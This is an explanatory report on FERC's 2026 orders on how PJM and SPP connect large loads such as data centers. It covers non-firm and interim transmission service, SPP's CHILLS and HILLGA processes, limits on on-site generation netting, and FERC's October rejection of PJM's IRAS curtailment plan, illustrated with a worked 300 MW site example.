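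PJM proposed to start all three services on June 1, 2029. It said it needed new software to tell different kinds of load apart and could not include firm contract demand service in its capacity auctions any sooner. FERC found the explanation too vague and told PJM to reconsider, particularly for the two non-firm services, which need no capacity. Constellation pointed out that PJM hoped to start its own "connect and manage" program, which also involves curtailing particular loads, in July 2027. PJM's answer to FERC was due on August 17, 2026.

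### SPP's seven-year service

On June 5, 2026, FERC accepted SPP's interruptible service, called conditional high impact large load service (CHILLS). Utility Dive reported that SPP requires each transmission customer to have enough generation for its load, and that the plants providing it often need network upgrades that take years. A new data center may therefore have to wait for both a power plant and transmission lines.

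Under CHILLS, a supplier can use spare transmission capacity for the part of a large load that it cannot yet serve on a firm basis. SPP may cut the service when its lines are congested or in an emergency. The supplier can use the service until it has the generation and upgrades for firm service, but for no more than seven years. FERC says the limit is meant to make suppliers arrange firm service instead of relying on spare capacity indefinitely. A supplier that has not done so after seven years would presumably have to find another source of power for that part of the load or shut it down.

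Data centers can use PJM's interim service only while they wait for network upgrades. They can also use SPP's while they wait for generation, which makes sense in a region where each supplier has to secure its own. PJM buys capacity for the whole region, so a data center there has to wait for its own plant only if it chooses to build one. PJM's contract demand services, unlike CHILLS, have no time limit.

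SPP's penalties are also milder. A customer that exceeds its reserved amount pays a penalty, but SPP does not suspend or end its service, whereas PJM will. Constellation asked FERC to apply SPP's approach in PJM, and FERC answered that regions may differ. The transmission owners had argued that more depends on the customer in PJM because customers there may install and operate their own control equipment. Large loads in SPP must also meet separate operating requirements, including a limit on how fast their demand can change.

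### A 300 MW site that can give up 100 MW

The lines serving the 300 MW data center from the previous section can carry only 200 MW at peak. If PJM opens the new services to data centers without their own plants, the data center's supplier could take 200 MW of firm contract demand service and 100 MW of non-firm service. FERC does not allow the supplier to combine the non-firm service with ordinary network service.

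If PJM cuts the 100 MW for an illustrative 60 hours a year, the site loses 100 × 60, or 6,000 MWh. At full load all year, it would use 300 × 8,760, or 2,628,000 MWh, so the loss is about 0.23 percent. The loss is proportional to the hours cut, so 600 hours would raise it to about 2.3 percent.

The site could also open with only the 200 MW of firm service. It would then use 876,000 MWh a year less than the full 300 MW site. Adding the non-firm service recovers 870,000 MWh of that, or more than 99 percent. For an owner who would otherwise wait years for the last 100 MW, the service is valuable even if cuts are several times more frequent than assumed here.

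The annual percentage gives little information about the depth or length of each cut. In each of those 60 hours, the site has to draw only two-thirds of its normal power from the grid, by delaying or moving computing work or by using batteries or generators. The cuts could be many short interruptions or a few long ones during a heat wave, and the long ones would need far more stored energy.

PJM also wanted each type of service to have its own feeder, the cable from the substation to the site. The data center would then have had to decide in advance which third of its equipment could lose power. FERC saw no good reason to require separate feeders and suggested treating the first 200 MW on a shared feeder as firm and anything above it as non-firm, so the owner could choose what to turn off each time.

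This arrangement solves the problem on the line but adds no generation. PJM still has to buy capacity for the 200 MW of firm service, as it would for any other new load. It buys none for the other 100 MW, which it may cut if the region runs short. Even after that cut, the site adds up to 200 MW of demand during a shortage. In all other hours, the region's existing plants have to produce up to 300 MW more than before.

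The transmission line and the region's generation may run short at different hours. Maintenance on a nearby line could force a cut on a mild April day when the region has plenty of generation. A winter cold spell could disable gas plants while the line still has spare capacity. If the two kinds of shortage fall at different times, the site faces more than the 60 hours of cuts that the line alone would cause.

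### Whether upgrades are avoided or only delayed

FERC argues that non-firm service benefits other customers as well as data centers. New lines come in large sizes, so a region often has spare transmission capacity that firm customers are already paying for. If a data center pays to use it, the revenue reduces what firm customers owe. They may also avoid paying for a new line needed for only a few hours a year.

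The market monitor doubts that the savings will last. It argued that if customers can later convert from firm contract demand to full network service, PJM has to plan as though they all will, because lines take so long to build. The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative had a similar concern about non-firm service, that a data center in an area with plenty of spare transmission capacity might rarely be cut, pay a low rate for years and then move to firm service once the lines filled up. The transmission owners said it was not yet clear that non-firm customers would need fewer upgrades.

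FERC replied that customers cannot switch to firm service at will. A supplier that wants firm service has to apply, go through a study and wait for any upgrades, so PJM has no duty to build in advance for a request that may never come. This answers the claim that PJM must plan for everyone's full demand now, but there could still be a large bill later if several data centers in the same area ask for firm service at about the same time, perhaps after a summer of frequent cuts.

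That outcome is plausible because firm customers have first claim on the lines. As homes, factories and other data centers add firm demand, less transmission capacity is left for the 300 MW site's last 100 MW, and its 60 hours of cuts could grow to several hundred. The site's owner may eventually prefer to wait for an upgrade, and PJM would then have to plan the line it had avoided.

Whether upgrades are avoided or only delayed also depends on the service. PJM's interim service and SPP's CHILLS only delay them, since both are supposed to lead to firm service. Firm contract demand service avoids upgrades for demand above its ceiling, but only as long as the ceiling doesn't change. Non-firm contract demand service is the most likely to avoid upgrades permanently, because it has no end date and PJM does not plan for it.

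Even delaying a new transmission line can save money, because many proposed data centers may never open. A grid operator that waits can see which ones do before it commits other customers to paying for the line. If it waits too long, a large site that has become important to the area may face years of worsening power cuts while the line is built.

PJM also warned that filling spare capacity would push lines closer to their limits and leave less room for unexpected failures. FERC called this speculative but gave PJM two possible remedies. PJM can hold back a larger safety margin when granting non-firm service, or it can ask FERC to change the service's priority if operators make frequent manual adjustments. The first would leave less non-firm service to sell, and the second would probably mean earlier cuts. Either could push more data centers toward firm service and the upgrades that come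 with it.

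## Connecting a power plant built for a nearby data center

Flexible transmission service adds no generation. A data center can add some by arranging for a new power plant to be built, but the plant needs its own connection to the grid, and getting one in PJM can take years.

### Why a plant next door still has to wait

PJM studies new plants in groups, in three rounds. According to FERC, the group under study in June 2026 was due to finish negotiating its connection agreements in February 2027. Except for 51 projects that PJM added in 2025 to ease the coming shortage, the plants in that group applied by September 2021 and will have waited more than five years. When a project drops out, PJM may have to study others again. The Clean Energy Buyers Association told FERC that developers file several requests just to learn the cost and timing at each location, and that they cause long delays when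 they withdraw late.

PJM studies the plant and the data center separately, so having a customer next door does not shorten the plant's wait to connect. If each is 300 MW, engineers run one study in which the plant's power flows to users across the region, and another in which the data center draws on plants across the region. Either study may show an overloaded line. In a joint study, most of the plant's power goes to the data center, and flows on distant lines barely change.

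Commissioner Rosner wrote in January that the effects of a matched plant and load "effectively cancel each other out". His statement accompanies FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions, Subject to Condition* (2026), which approved SPP's process for such pairs. In its June order to PJM, FERC calls a large load "electrically proximate" to a plant if the pair affects the grid as though both were at the same substation, except for effects on the lines between them. FERC gives the example of a plant and load two substations apart, and accepts that a narrower definition may suit PJM's network.

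The plant's and the data center's effects on the grid cancel out only while both are running. If the data center shuts down, the plant's power has to go elsewhere. Load-limited interconnection deals with this by limiting the plant's output to what the data center needs. It doesn't help when the plant shuts down and the data center has to draw power from elsewhere, so the data center still needs its own study and transmission service.

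### SPP's process for plants that serve large loads

SPP's process, the High Impact Large Load Generation Assessment (HILLGA), is optional and covers new plants and plant expansions that serve a specific large load. SPP told FERC that data centers wanted plants sooner than its ordinary studies allowed. Requests to connect loads of more than 100 MW had fallen from nearly 11 GW in 2022 to about 6 GW in 2024, and SPP thought its slow studies might be one reason.

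An owner can apply at any time but must show that the project is serious by having control of the site, a definite connection point and evidence of progress, such as a signed contract or an application for a land-use permit. The plant must start operating within five years of the study agreement. SPP charges a nonrefundable fee of $20,000 and requires a study deposit of $250,000, or $500,000 for requests above 500 MW. It also requires security of $8,000 for each megawatt the plant may send out, or $2.4 million for 300 MW. The fee and the security are twice those in the ordinary process.

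The plant must connect within two substations of the data center, or within one if it connects to a 765 kV line. It may serve several large loads if the whole group involves no more than five substations. SPP also caps the plant's accredited capacity at 125 percent of the load it serves, or at 110 percent plus the region's reserve margin if that is higher. For a 300 MW data center, the cap would be at least 375 MW. The capacity above the data center's load covers the reserves that the data center's supplier must hold once the data center has long-term firm service.

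Enchanted Rock, a company that builds on-site power systems, asked SPP to raise the cap from 125 percent to 150 percent. It said data center operators want power available 99.9 to 99.999 percent of the time and need spare generators to get it. SPP answered that owners may install as many spare generators as they like, because the cap limits only how much power the plant has a right to send to the grid. Enchanted Rock then dropped its request.

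SPP studies each application separately and checks only what upgrades the local area needs to take the plant's output. It allows 90 days for that study and 150 days for the whole process, including the connection agreement. The ordinary process is designed to take 12 months. SPP keeps HILLGA plants out of the studies under way so that these plants cannot raise upgrade costs for developers already in the ordinary queue. Outside consultants, paid from the applicants' deposits, do most of the work.

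In exchange for the narrower study, the plant's output in each hour may not exceed the data center's forecast demand, except when SPP needs more in an emergency. If the forecast is too high, the plant can send surplus power onto a network that SPP has studied only locally. SPP's market monitor supported the plan but had been concerned that large loads had no incentive to forecast accurately.

The connection also expires five years after the plant starts operating. An owner who wants to stay connected must go through the ordinary process, which includes a wider study. HILLGA may therefore postpone some upgrades that the owner will have to pay for later. Until the plant has an ordinary connection, its power can reach the data center only over non-firm service or firm service lasting less than a year.

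SPP is merging its ordinary interconnection process with transmission planning under a plan FERC accepted in *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions Subject to Condition* (2026), effective March 1. Large loads will keep using HILLGA, according to White & Case's *FERC approves SPP consolidated generator interconnection and transmission planning process*.

### Three approaches for PJM

The three approaches in FERC's June order differ in how much power may reach the grid and how long the service could last. FERC did not ask PJM to copy HILLGA.

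| Approach | Limit on power sent to the grid | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|
| Plant matched to a large load | The load's hourly forecast | Interim for a nearby load; possibly permanent for a co-located one |
| New plant and load behind an existing plant's connection | The amount in the existing plant's agreement | Interim or permanent |
| New plant and load behind a new shared connection | Zero | Interim or permanent |

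The first approach resembles HILLGA. If the data center is nearby but has its own grid connection, the plant's power travels over the transmission system. FERC thinks the service should then last only until the plant obtains an ordinary connection. If the plant and data center are co-located, they can keep the plant's power off the transmission system. FERC sees no operating or planning risk in that arrangement, so it may be reasonable to make it permanent.

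The same reasoning applies to the third approach. In the second approach, some power may still flow out, but no more than PJM has already studied and approved for the existing plant. Constellation, which owns many existing plants, argued for this approach because the new power plant and data center can use studies and upgrades that are already complete. It could be the fastest of the three, but only at existing plants with suitable land and a willing owner.

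PJM's tariff already offers some shortcuts for new plants with co-located loads. An owner can request a connection smaller than the plant's full output, connect provisionally, or use spare room in an existing plant's connection. FERC accepted PJM's clarifications of these rules in April, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Further Compliance Filing in PJM Co-Location Proceedings* (2026). Eolian and two other companies wanted further changes because they feared that PJM would study a data center and its battery as if both drew full power from the grid at once, even though the owner could prevent that. FERC declined to require a change, noting that PJM had already agreed to assume that batteries charge off-peak.

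FERC left open whether plants on a load-limited connection could sell in PJM's energy and capacity markets, and how much capacity PJM would credit them with. If PJM counted the data center's demand but not its plant, it would buy capacity elsewhere for a load that already had some of its own. If it counted the plant's full capacity, it would rely on output that the connection might not let the plant deliver to other customers.

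### What happens at the 300 MW site

Suppose the 300 MW data center from the previous sections arranges for a 320 MW plant two substations away, on an output-matching connection. If the data center's forecast demand for an hour is 240 MW, the operator holds the plant to 240 MW and the other 80 MW stays idle. If the data center uses 250 MW, plants elsewhere supply the extra 10 MW, and if it uses 230 MW, the surplus 10 MW flows to other customers.

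Suppose the plant trips, meaning it disconnects suddenly because of a fault. Its output falls from 240 MW to zero, but the computers keep running. Other plants have to make up the 240 MW from their reserves, and the lines into the area have to carry it. At peak, the lines in this example can carry only 200 MW, so the data center has to shed 40 MW at once or risk overloading them. If it were using its full 300 MW, it would have to shed 100 MW.

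If the same plant is co-located, the result depends on the transmission service the supplier chose. With 200 MW of firm contract demand service, the site can draw 200 MW from the grid when the plant trips, and its control equipment must cut the other 40 MW. With a reservation of 0 MW, the site must cut all 240 MW or switch to batteries and backup generators. An hourly limit on the plant's output cannot help, because the problem arises within seconds and comes from the load.

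A data center two substations away from its plant takes all its power through the grid, even when the plant is running, so its supplier needs transmission service for the full 240 MW at all hours, not just when the plant is out. FERC told PJM to consider which transmission service would suit a plant and data center connected this way. Under HILLGA, the supplier arranges transmission service separately.

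### Netting on-site generation against demand

A data center can also put generators behind its own meter, where they supply the site without using the grid. Under PJM's old rule, a supplier on network service could subtract this generation from the site's demand without limit. A 300 MW site that generated all its own power could count as having zero demand, so PJM planned no lines and bought no capacity for it. PJM still had to serve the site if its generators failed.

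In June, FERC limited netting to 50 MW of load at any one location. The 300 MW site would now count as at least 250 MW if its supplier used network service. PJM had wanted to base the limit on generator size, which would have barred a site with more than 50 MW of generation from netting. FERC rejected that version because its December order had called for a limit on load, so a site with larger generators can still net 50 MW.

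Manufacturers and Amtrak asked for a threshold of at least 200 MW. They argued that factories and institutions were not causing the region's shortage, and that a 50 MW threshold would make many existing generators uneconomic. Constellation thought 50 MW was too high and saw no physical reason to allow netting for these sites while denying it to co-located loads. The developer EDF Power Solutions warned that companies would build several small loads close together to stay under the limit. FERC chose 50 MW so that PJM would plan for more of the demand it would have to serve if on-site generators failed. Ten sites that each net 50 MW would still leave 500 MW out of PJM's plans.

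Backup generators do not count toward the 50 MW threshold if they can run only for their own site when the power system is in trouble. PJM argued that counting them would discourage customers from installing equipment that helps in an emergency. During a winter storm in January 2026, the Department of Energy told PJM to call on backup generation before taking certain emergency steps.

Existing users of the old rule have three years to adjust, and those with contracts in place by December 18, 2025 can keep using it until those contracts end. FERC also exempted certain cogeneration plants, which produce electricity and useful heat, if the load stops whenever the plant does. National Law Review gives the example of a factory that cannot run without the plant's steam. A data center that shuts down whenever its ordinary gas plant does would affect the grid in the same way but would not qualify.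 Its supplier would have to use contract demand service to avoid paying for grid capacity that the site does not use.

### PJM's expedited track for large plants

PJM has also created an Expedited Interconnection Track for large plants, which does not require a nearby data center or limit output to one customer's demand. FERC approved it on June 9, and it took effect on July 31, 2026. PJM will consider up to ten requests per calendar year, in the order they arrive, until the track closes at the end of 2027. It expects to sign a connection agreement about ten months after receiving a complete application.

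A project must have at least 250 MW of accredited capacity and a commitment from the relevant state authorities to support faster siting. The 320 MW plant would need an accreditation of just over 78 percent to reach 250 MW. PJM chose this threshold as a compromise between 100 MW and 500 MW, so that each study would bring a substantial amount of capacity.

For a data center that wants to add to the region's supply, the advantage of this track over load-limited service is that the plant can sell power and capacity across the region, and PJM does not have to limit its output when the data center uses less. But the plant's study has to cover those wider flows, which may require upgrades that a plant serving only the data center would avoid.

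Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro and others objected that ten projects a year were too few. Twenty projects of the minimum size would add 5,000 MW of accredited capacity, less than the 6,600 MW by which PJM's December 2025 auction fell short. Larger projects could close that gap, but demand is still growing, and the plants have to be built after the agreements are signed. PJM's one-time round in 2025 had 51 projects totaling 11,800 MW of rated capacity. Vistra complained that PJM had not shown how the new track would get plants into near-term auctions in a way that its existing processes could not.

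### The dispute over existing plants

A data center can avoid waiting for construction by connecting to an existing plant. Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* quotes FERC's finding that "significant delays" in connecting plants and loads had led data centers to prefer co-location. But other customers can no longer use the power that an existing plant sells to a data center. Mondaq's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location* lists the effect on resource adequacy among the most contested issues.

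FERC allows these arrangements on several conditions. Before the plant can serve a co-located load that is not on network service, its owner must give up the capacity rights for that part of its output. PJM must also study how the change affects the network. For example, if a plant supports the lines or voltage near a city, sending less of its power to the grid may overload lines that bring in replacement power. The owner must pay for any upgrades the change requires and wait until they are in service before the plant serves the load.

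The utilities Exelon and FirstEnergy objected to charging the plant's owner for these upgrades. They argued that all customers normally share the cost of transmission, and that a data center that pays only for specific upgrades could avoid paying its share of the wider network's cost. FERC replied that PJM's tariff already requires an owner to pay for upgrades caused by changes to its plant. The data center's supplier still has to pay separately for transmission service.

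Constellation wanted plants to keep their capacity rights if their data centers would shut down or use backup power in an emergency, freeing the plants to serve the grid. FERC refused because a capacity resource must also offer its power in the market every day, which a plant committed to a data center could not do. Other plants would be providing more for the same payment. That is a sound reason not to pay Constellation's plants in full, but the arrangement might still be useful in an emergency. A smaller payment for emergency supply might have addressed FERC's objection.

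The upgrades protect the network, and other customers do not pay for them, but they do not replace the lost supply. If a plant commits 300 MW to a data center, the region has 300 MW less rated capacity for everyone else. The same data center on ordinary network service would instead add 300 MW of demand, widening the gap between supply and demand by roughly the same amount. Pairing with an existing plant is therefore not much worse for the region than an ordinary connection, but a new plant can offset the new demand, while an existing one does not. To address the supply problem, FERC (2025) separately told PJM in December to report on ways to add generating capacity faster.

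## PJM's plan to curtail data centers without new capacity, and why FERC rejected most of it

PJM needs more generating capacity than its auctions have been able to buy. In August 2026, it asked FERC to let it cut power to new data centers that had not brought new capacity, and to do so before calling on the customers it pays to reduce demand. PJM (2026) called this a "condition on taking transmission service". None of the routes in the June orders is such a condition. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9.

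### Two auctions in a row fell short

PJM held its latest capacity auction from June 30 to July 7, 2026, for the year that begins in June 2028. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) says that PJM secured 149,182 MW of accredited capacity, including what some utilities arrange for themselves outside the auction. That was 6,831 MW less than the 156,013 MW PJM needed to meet its reliability criterion. The price reached the cap of $325 per day for each megawatt of accredited capacity. In the December 2025 auction, the price had also reached the cap, then $333.44, and PJM had fallen about 6,600 MW short.

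The price cap explains little of the July shortfall. Sellers offered 139,595 MW in the auction, and PJM accepted 138,318 MW. Accepting every offer, whatever its price, would have added only 1,277 MW and left PJM more than 5,500 MW short. The cap may matter more over several years, and PJM acknowledges that it can reduce investment. FERC extended the cap in April to limit price swings while PJM works on broader market reforms, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026).

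High prices have so far produced little construction. Capacity cost $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2024, and every auction since has cleared above $269. New plants and upgrades to existing ones supplied only 525 MW in the July auction, down from 774 MW in December. PJM bought about 3,700 MW more in July than in December, mainly because it credited existing resources with more capacity and owners left less capacity out of the auction.

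PJM secured a reserve margin of 14.7 percent in the auction, against a target of 20 percent. It expects to operate with thinner reserves and more risk in 2028, though the shortfall does not mean there will be blackouts. Under PJM's tariff, three consecutive auctions more than one percentage point below the target trigger an emergency purchase of capacity. July's auction was the second, and PJM decided not to wait for a third.

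### From volunteers to a requirement

In August 2025, PJM first proposed a special status for data centers, called "non-capacity-backed load". The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PJM Proposes Non-Capacity Backed Load Arrangements for New Large Loads* (2025) explains that PJM would have asked new loads above 50 MW to volunteer to be cut first in a shortage, in return for paying nothing for capacity. If too few volunteered, PJM would have required some of them to take that status.

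In stakeholder comments that PJM (2025) published the same month, one opponent raised the objection that later defeated the August 2026 plan, predicting that a mandatory version "would almost certainly fail" FERC's nondiscrimination standards. The opponent also criticized the voluntary version, arguing that data centers would be unlikely to accept less reliable service and would have to build redundant backup systems.

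PJM's members sent the board twelve competing proposals, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026). In January 2026, the board chose the package described earlier, which combined a voluntary program for customers who bring generation with "connect and manage" for those who do not.

PJM's independent market monitor proposed a queue in which large loads would wait to come online until the region had enough capacity and transmission to serve them, RTO Insider reports. In a November 2025 complaint, it asked FERC to confirm that PJM could make them wait. FERC denied it in March 2026 as procedurally inadequate, but said the denial was "unrelated to the gravity of the issues", according to a summary by NYSRC (2026), the New York State Reliability Council. The monitor's queue would have kept data centers from widening the shortage, but it could have delayed them for as long as power plants take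 to build, whereas connect and manage would have let them open and bear the risk of a shortage.

Data center companies wanted rules for the voluntary half of the package. In March, their trade group, the Data Center Coalition, made a joint request to PJM with Google, Meta, Amazon's data center business and others. The coalition's *Draft Issue Charge* (2026) points out that PJM's governing documents did not define how to recognize generation that a customer brings. PJM's members later endorsed a voluntary registry to match large loads with new plants, but the board turned it down in July. The board's chair, Paula Conboy, wrote that the registry "would not provide sufficient assurance" of covering the shortfall, according to E&E News' *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*.

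### Who could lose power, and when

In the August filing, connect and manage became Interim Resource Adequacy Service (IRAS). IRAS covered a case the June orders leave open, in which a data center needs no new lines but adds to a regional shortage of power plants. The data center could still have connected without bringing capacity and taken ordinary network service, but PJM could then have cut its power before that of other customers with the same service.

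PJM's plan covered large loads, defined as customers with a peak of at least 50 MW at one electrical site, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*. In some configurations, PJM would have added together the loads of affiliated facilities within a mile of each other, so a developer could not easily avoid the plan by splitting a campus into smaller pieces.

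IRAS applied to large loads entering service after June 1, 2027, and to later expansions at sites previously too small to qualify. PJM's wording seems to leave out expansions at sites already above 50 MW, which would be a sizable gap if an existing campus doubled its demand. PJM also excluded areas where a utility supplies its own capacity instead of relying on the auction.

PJM could have called for cuts only when supply might be too low to maintain required reserves, or when the grid was close to a limit beyond which outages could cascade. Before calling for them, it would have run the available plants and called on customers who reduce their use in response to energy prices. It would also have curtailed non-firm trades with neighboring regions and, where it could, non-firm transmission service.

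PJM would have used IRAS next, before turning to "pre-emergency load management", in which customers cut their electricity use under paid commitments. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), a fact sheet, shows eight steps after pre-emergency load management, ending with the forced disconnection of customers.

Christopher Pilong, PJM's senior director of operations planning, told FERC that this order gave PJM a step "prior to impacting existing customers". He also said a data center under IRAS would not face routine cuts. PJM would determine how much load it could curtail in each area, and curtail it only if real-time conditions required. The plan included payment for actual reductions.

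PJM would have told each local utility how many megawatts to shed and left the states and utilities to decide which large loads to cut. A site with backup generators could have switched to them and kept its computers running.

### How a data center could leave interim status

A data center could avoid the cuts by bringing new capacity, which PJM called "Bring Your Own New Capacity" (BYONC). PJM required the capacity to be "new and not repackaged", so a contract with an existing plant would not have counted. A data center could combine several resources or share a plant with other data centers, as long as nobody counted the same megawatt twice.

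The owner also had to offer the capacity in PJM's auctions for ten consecutive years and accept whatever price they set. An arrangement took effect only once the capacity had cleared an auction, so a signed contract or a half-built plant did not protect a data center from curtailment. These rules would have kept a data center from claiming credit for a plant that then sold its capacity elsewhere or closed after a year or two.

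PJM could also have credited a data center with capacity from the separate backstop procurement. IRAS would not have applied in a year when new large loads without their own capacity caused no shortfall. If the region passed a test in the tariff, presumably for having enough capacity, three years in a row, PJM would have redefined "new" to cover only loads that arrived after the region next failed the test. Data centers that had waited out the shortage would then have left interim status permanently.

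In the first years, few data centers could have avoided curtailment by bringing new capacity. PJM's expedited track for power plants requires a construction schedule that leads to operation within three years, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026). A plant that applied when the track opened in July 2026 might not run until 2029, two years after IRAS was due to start. The first ordinary study group under PJM's new process contains 715 projects with 201.5 GW of rated capacity, but many projects with signed connection agreements remain unbuilt or face delays from permitting and equipment shortages.

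The plan would also have changed how much capacity PJM buys. PJM proposed to exclude growth in large loads without new capacity from the demand curve, starting with the year that begins in June 2029. The demand curve sets how much capacity PJM will buy at each price in its auction. PJM argued that other customers should not pay the higher prices this growth would cause.

PJM's argument does not address a drawback of the exclusion. If PJM buys no capacity for a data center, that data center cannot get firm supply by paying the auction price, even when existing plants are available. The auction could also meet its lowered target while the region was still short of power for everyone connected to the grid. PJM would have expected to cover that shortfall by curtailing data centers.

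### How much capacity a 300 MW site would need

The rated capacity that a 300 MW data center would have to bring depends on how PJM accredits it:

Rated capacity needed = peak demand × capacity requirement factor ÷ accreditation factor

PJM's capacity requirement factor for the year beginning in June 2028 is 0.9401. The factor is below 1 because it is measured in accredited capacity, which is lower than rated capacity. PJM wants rated capacity 20 percent above peak demand, and its resources are accredited at an average of about 78 percent of their rated capacity, so the factor is roughly 1.20 × 0.783, or 0.94. The 300 MW site therefore needs 300 × 0.9401, or 282 MW of accredited capacity. Two dozen such sites would need as much capacity as PJM was short in July.

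PJM's auction figures imply an accreditation of 79 percent for gas. The price cap for PJM's reference plant, a gas turbine, is $256.75 per rated megawatt, equivalent to $325 per accredited megawatt. The battery and solar factors in this table are assumptions to illustrate the arithmetic, and PJM's actual ratings vary by year and technology.

| New resource | Accreditation factor | Rated capacity for a 300 MW site |
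|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine (PJM's reference plant) | 79% | 357 MW |
| Four-hour battery | 50% (assumed) | 564 MW |
| Solar | 10% (assumed) | 2,820 MW |

If the solar farm's average output were a fifth of its rating, it would produce nearly twice the energy the site uses in a year but only just meet the capacity requirement. The battery would produce no energy, but it would be much more useful in the few hours when supply is tight.

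The 320 MW gas plant from the previous section would not cover all of the data center's 300 MW demand. With an ordinary connection and the reference plant's accreditation, it would count as 253 MW, enough to cover 269 MW of demand (253 ÷ 0.9401). PJM could have cut the remaining 31 MW under IRAS.

PJM's filing also contains a stricter formula, under which a supplier must bring new capacity that "equals or exceeds" the peak demand of its new large loads. If PJM meant accredited megawatts, the site would need 300 MW of accredited capacity, which would take 380 MW of gas turbines.

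The factors change with each auction. For the December 2025 auction, Langbein (2025), in *27/28 BRA Results*, lists a requirement factor of 0.926 and an accreditation of 77 percent for the reference plant, which would put the gas figure at 361 MW. PJM proposed to fix the accredited value of a data center's new capacity in the first year of the arrangement. This would have protected battery owners from a later cut in their batteries' rating, but the region would have had to make up the difference.

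The 525 MW from new plants and upgrades in the July auction is less than two 300 MW sites would need. If PJM had put IRAS into effect in June 2027, most new data centers would probably have had to start in interim status.

### What FERC decided on October 9

FERC accepted two parts of the filing, the definition of a large load and the registry. The registry will record each large load's location, start date, peak demand, planned growth and backup generation. This should give PJM better data for its forecasts and show its operators where large loads could run on their own generators. PJM had agreed in advance that FERC could separate the parts of its filing, which helps explain how FERC could accept only these two.

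FERC rejected IRAS and the new-capacity rules. It found either that they appeared to be outside its jurisdiction or that PJM had not shown them to be just and reasonable and not unduly discriminatory, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, a law firm's running digest of decisions. The change to the auction's demand curve depended on these rules, so it presumably failed too. Commissioner Rosner agreed with the result and wrote a separate statement.

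PJM had tried to anticipate the jurisdictional problem by describing IRAS as "cooperative federalism", in which PJM would set the number of megawatts, and states and utilities would choose the customers and decide how to pay them. FERC still found that the plan "intrudes on state jurisdiction", as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. *Strike Two* (2026), from the gas industry publication Marcellus Drilling News, also gives state authority as the main reason for the rejection.

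PJM can already order a utility to shed load in an emergency, but the utility decides which customers lose power. Under IRAS, the order would have targeted retail customers based on their size, their start date and whether they had brought capacity. States set the terms on which retail customers receive power, and a requirement that some of them bring new capacity or lose power first in a shortage looks much like one of those terms. Letting the state choose which of the targeted data centers to curtail would not have changed which ones were targeted.

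The discrimination problem comes from the start date. Suppose one 300 MW data center opens in May 2027 and an identical one opens next door in July. Both take network service, and neither brings capacity. They add the same demand at peak, but PJM could have cut only the second under IRAS. Smaller customers that together added 300 MW after June 2027 would also have been exempt.

PJM answered that new large loads are a separate class because they cause the shortage, and that they could avoid the cuts by bringing new capacity. The first argument has some merit, since data centers account for nearly all of the growth in PJM's forecast. The second is weaker because so little new capacity is available in the first years. FERC law allows different treatment of customers who differ in a relevant way, and PJM had the burden of showing that new large loads did.

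PJM also compared IRAS with SPP's CHILLS, which likewise lets a load connect before it has enough generation. But CHILLS gives suppliers more time to meet their existing duty to secure capacity for their own customers, whereas IRAS would have created a new duty for one group of customers and imposed the lower priority on those that failed to meet it. The June orders avoid this problem by making curtailable service optional for data centers.

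Anyone who objected to the October order had 30 days, until November 9, to ask FERC for a rehearing, which is required before a court challenge. It is unclear whether anyone did. PJM can also file a new proposal. In November, it addressed a different part of the problem by proposing to study large loads and power plants in a single one-year review, as Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

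### What is left to states and utilities

The decision leaves the issue "largely in the hands of states", according to *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. A state could write a version of IRAS into retail terms, requiring a new data center to bring capacity or accept earlier cuts. PJM had already offered to help develop model terms for state commissions. At a FERC conference in July, commissioners said state action on retail rates and the order of cuts was critical.

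State rules would avoid the jurisdictional objection, but they are poorly suited to a regional shortage. If Virginia required its data centers to cut 1,000 MW in a heat wave, the power they freed would help every state in PJM. A state that had no such rule would share the benefit and might attract new data centers. The governors of all 13 PJM states agreed in January that data centers without new capacity should pay more, but each state would have to adopt its own rules.

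States also differ in what they can require. Those that still regulate power plants, unlike Pennsylvania, can have a utility arrange generation for a data center and keep the cost away from other customers. For example, on November 19, FERC authorized contracts under which a separate company will supply power for large loads to NIPSCO, the local utility in northern Indiana, which is outside PJM's territory.

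Under IRAS, utilities would have had to carry out the cuts and arrange any payment to the data centers. PJM's filing proposed language to protect parties from billing claims, which suggests the plan involved a lot of retail administration. Later, in November, the utility company Exelon asked FERC to order a "prompt" auction in PJM, as Howland (2026) reported in *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*. A prompt auction takes place shortly before the year it covers, so PJM would rely less on distant forecasts of data center demand.

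Consumer advocates have focused on who pays, and those from five states complained in July that FERC's June order to PJM did not settle who bears the cost of network upgrades, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*. Removing data centers from the auction forecast, as state advocates and the market monitor asked in November, would achieve much of what PJM had sought by changing the demand curve. But PJM would gain no new right to curtail those data centers, so all customers would share the resulting risk of shortages.

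### The separate backstop procurement

PJM filed the Reliability Backstop Procurement on July 31 to reduce the shortage that IRAS would have managed. It proposed a one-time purchase of up to 6,831 MW of accredited capacity, equal to the July auction's shortfall, from new plants, storage and demand reduction, with contracts of up to 15 years. PJM capped the average price at $555 per megawatt-day, about 70 percent above the auction price, to attract projects that the auction had not.

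PJM would have reduced the purchase by the amount of new capacity that data centers brought themselves. In an August 10 letter to state legislators, PJM (2026) said this adjustment left room for state programs. Electricity suppliers would have paid for the rest of the purchase, and states would have decided how to divide that cost between households and data centers. PJM said the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers, as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*.

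On September 29, FERC accepted the plan but suspended it for five months, until about the end of February 2027. It opened a hearing, to be conducted in writing, on how PJM would divide the cost, when transmission owners could leave the arrangement and how much collateral suppliers would have to post. These questions matter because a supplier could owe 15 years of payments for capacity meant to serve data centers that never open. FERC encouraged PJM to skip the hearing and file a better version.

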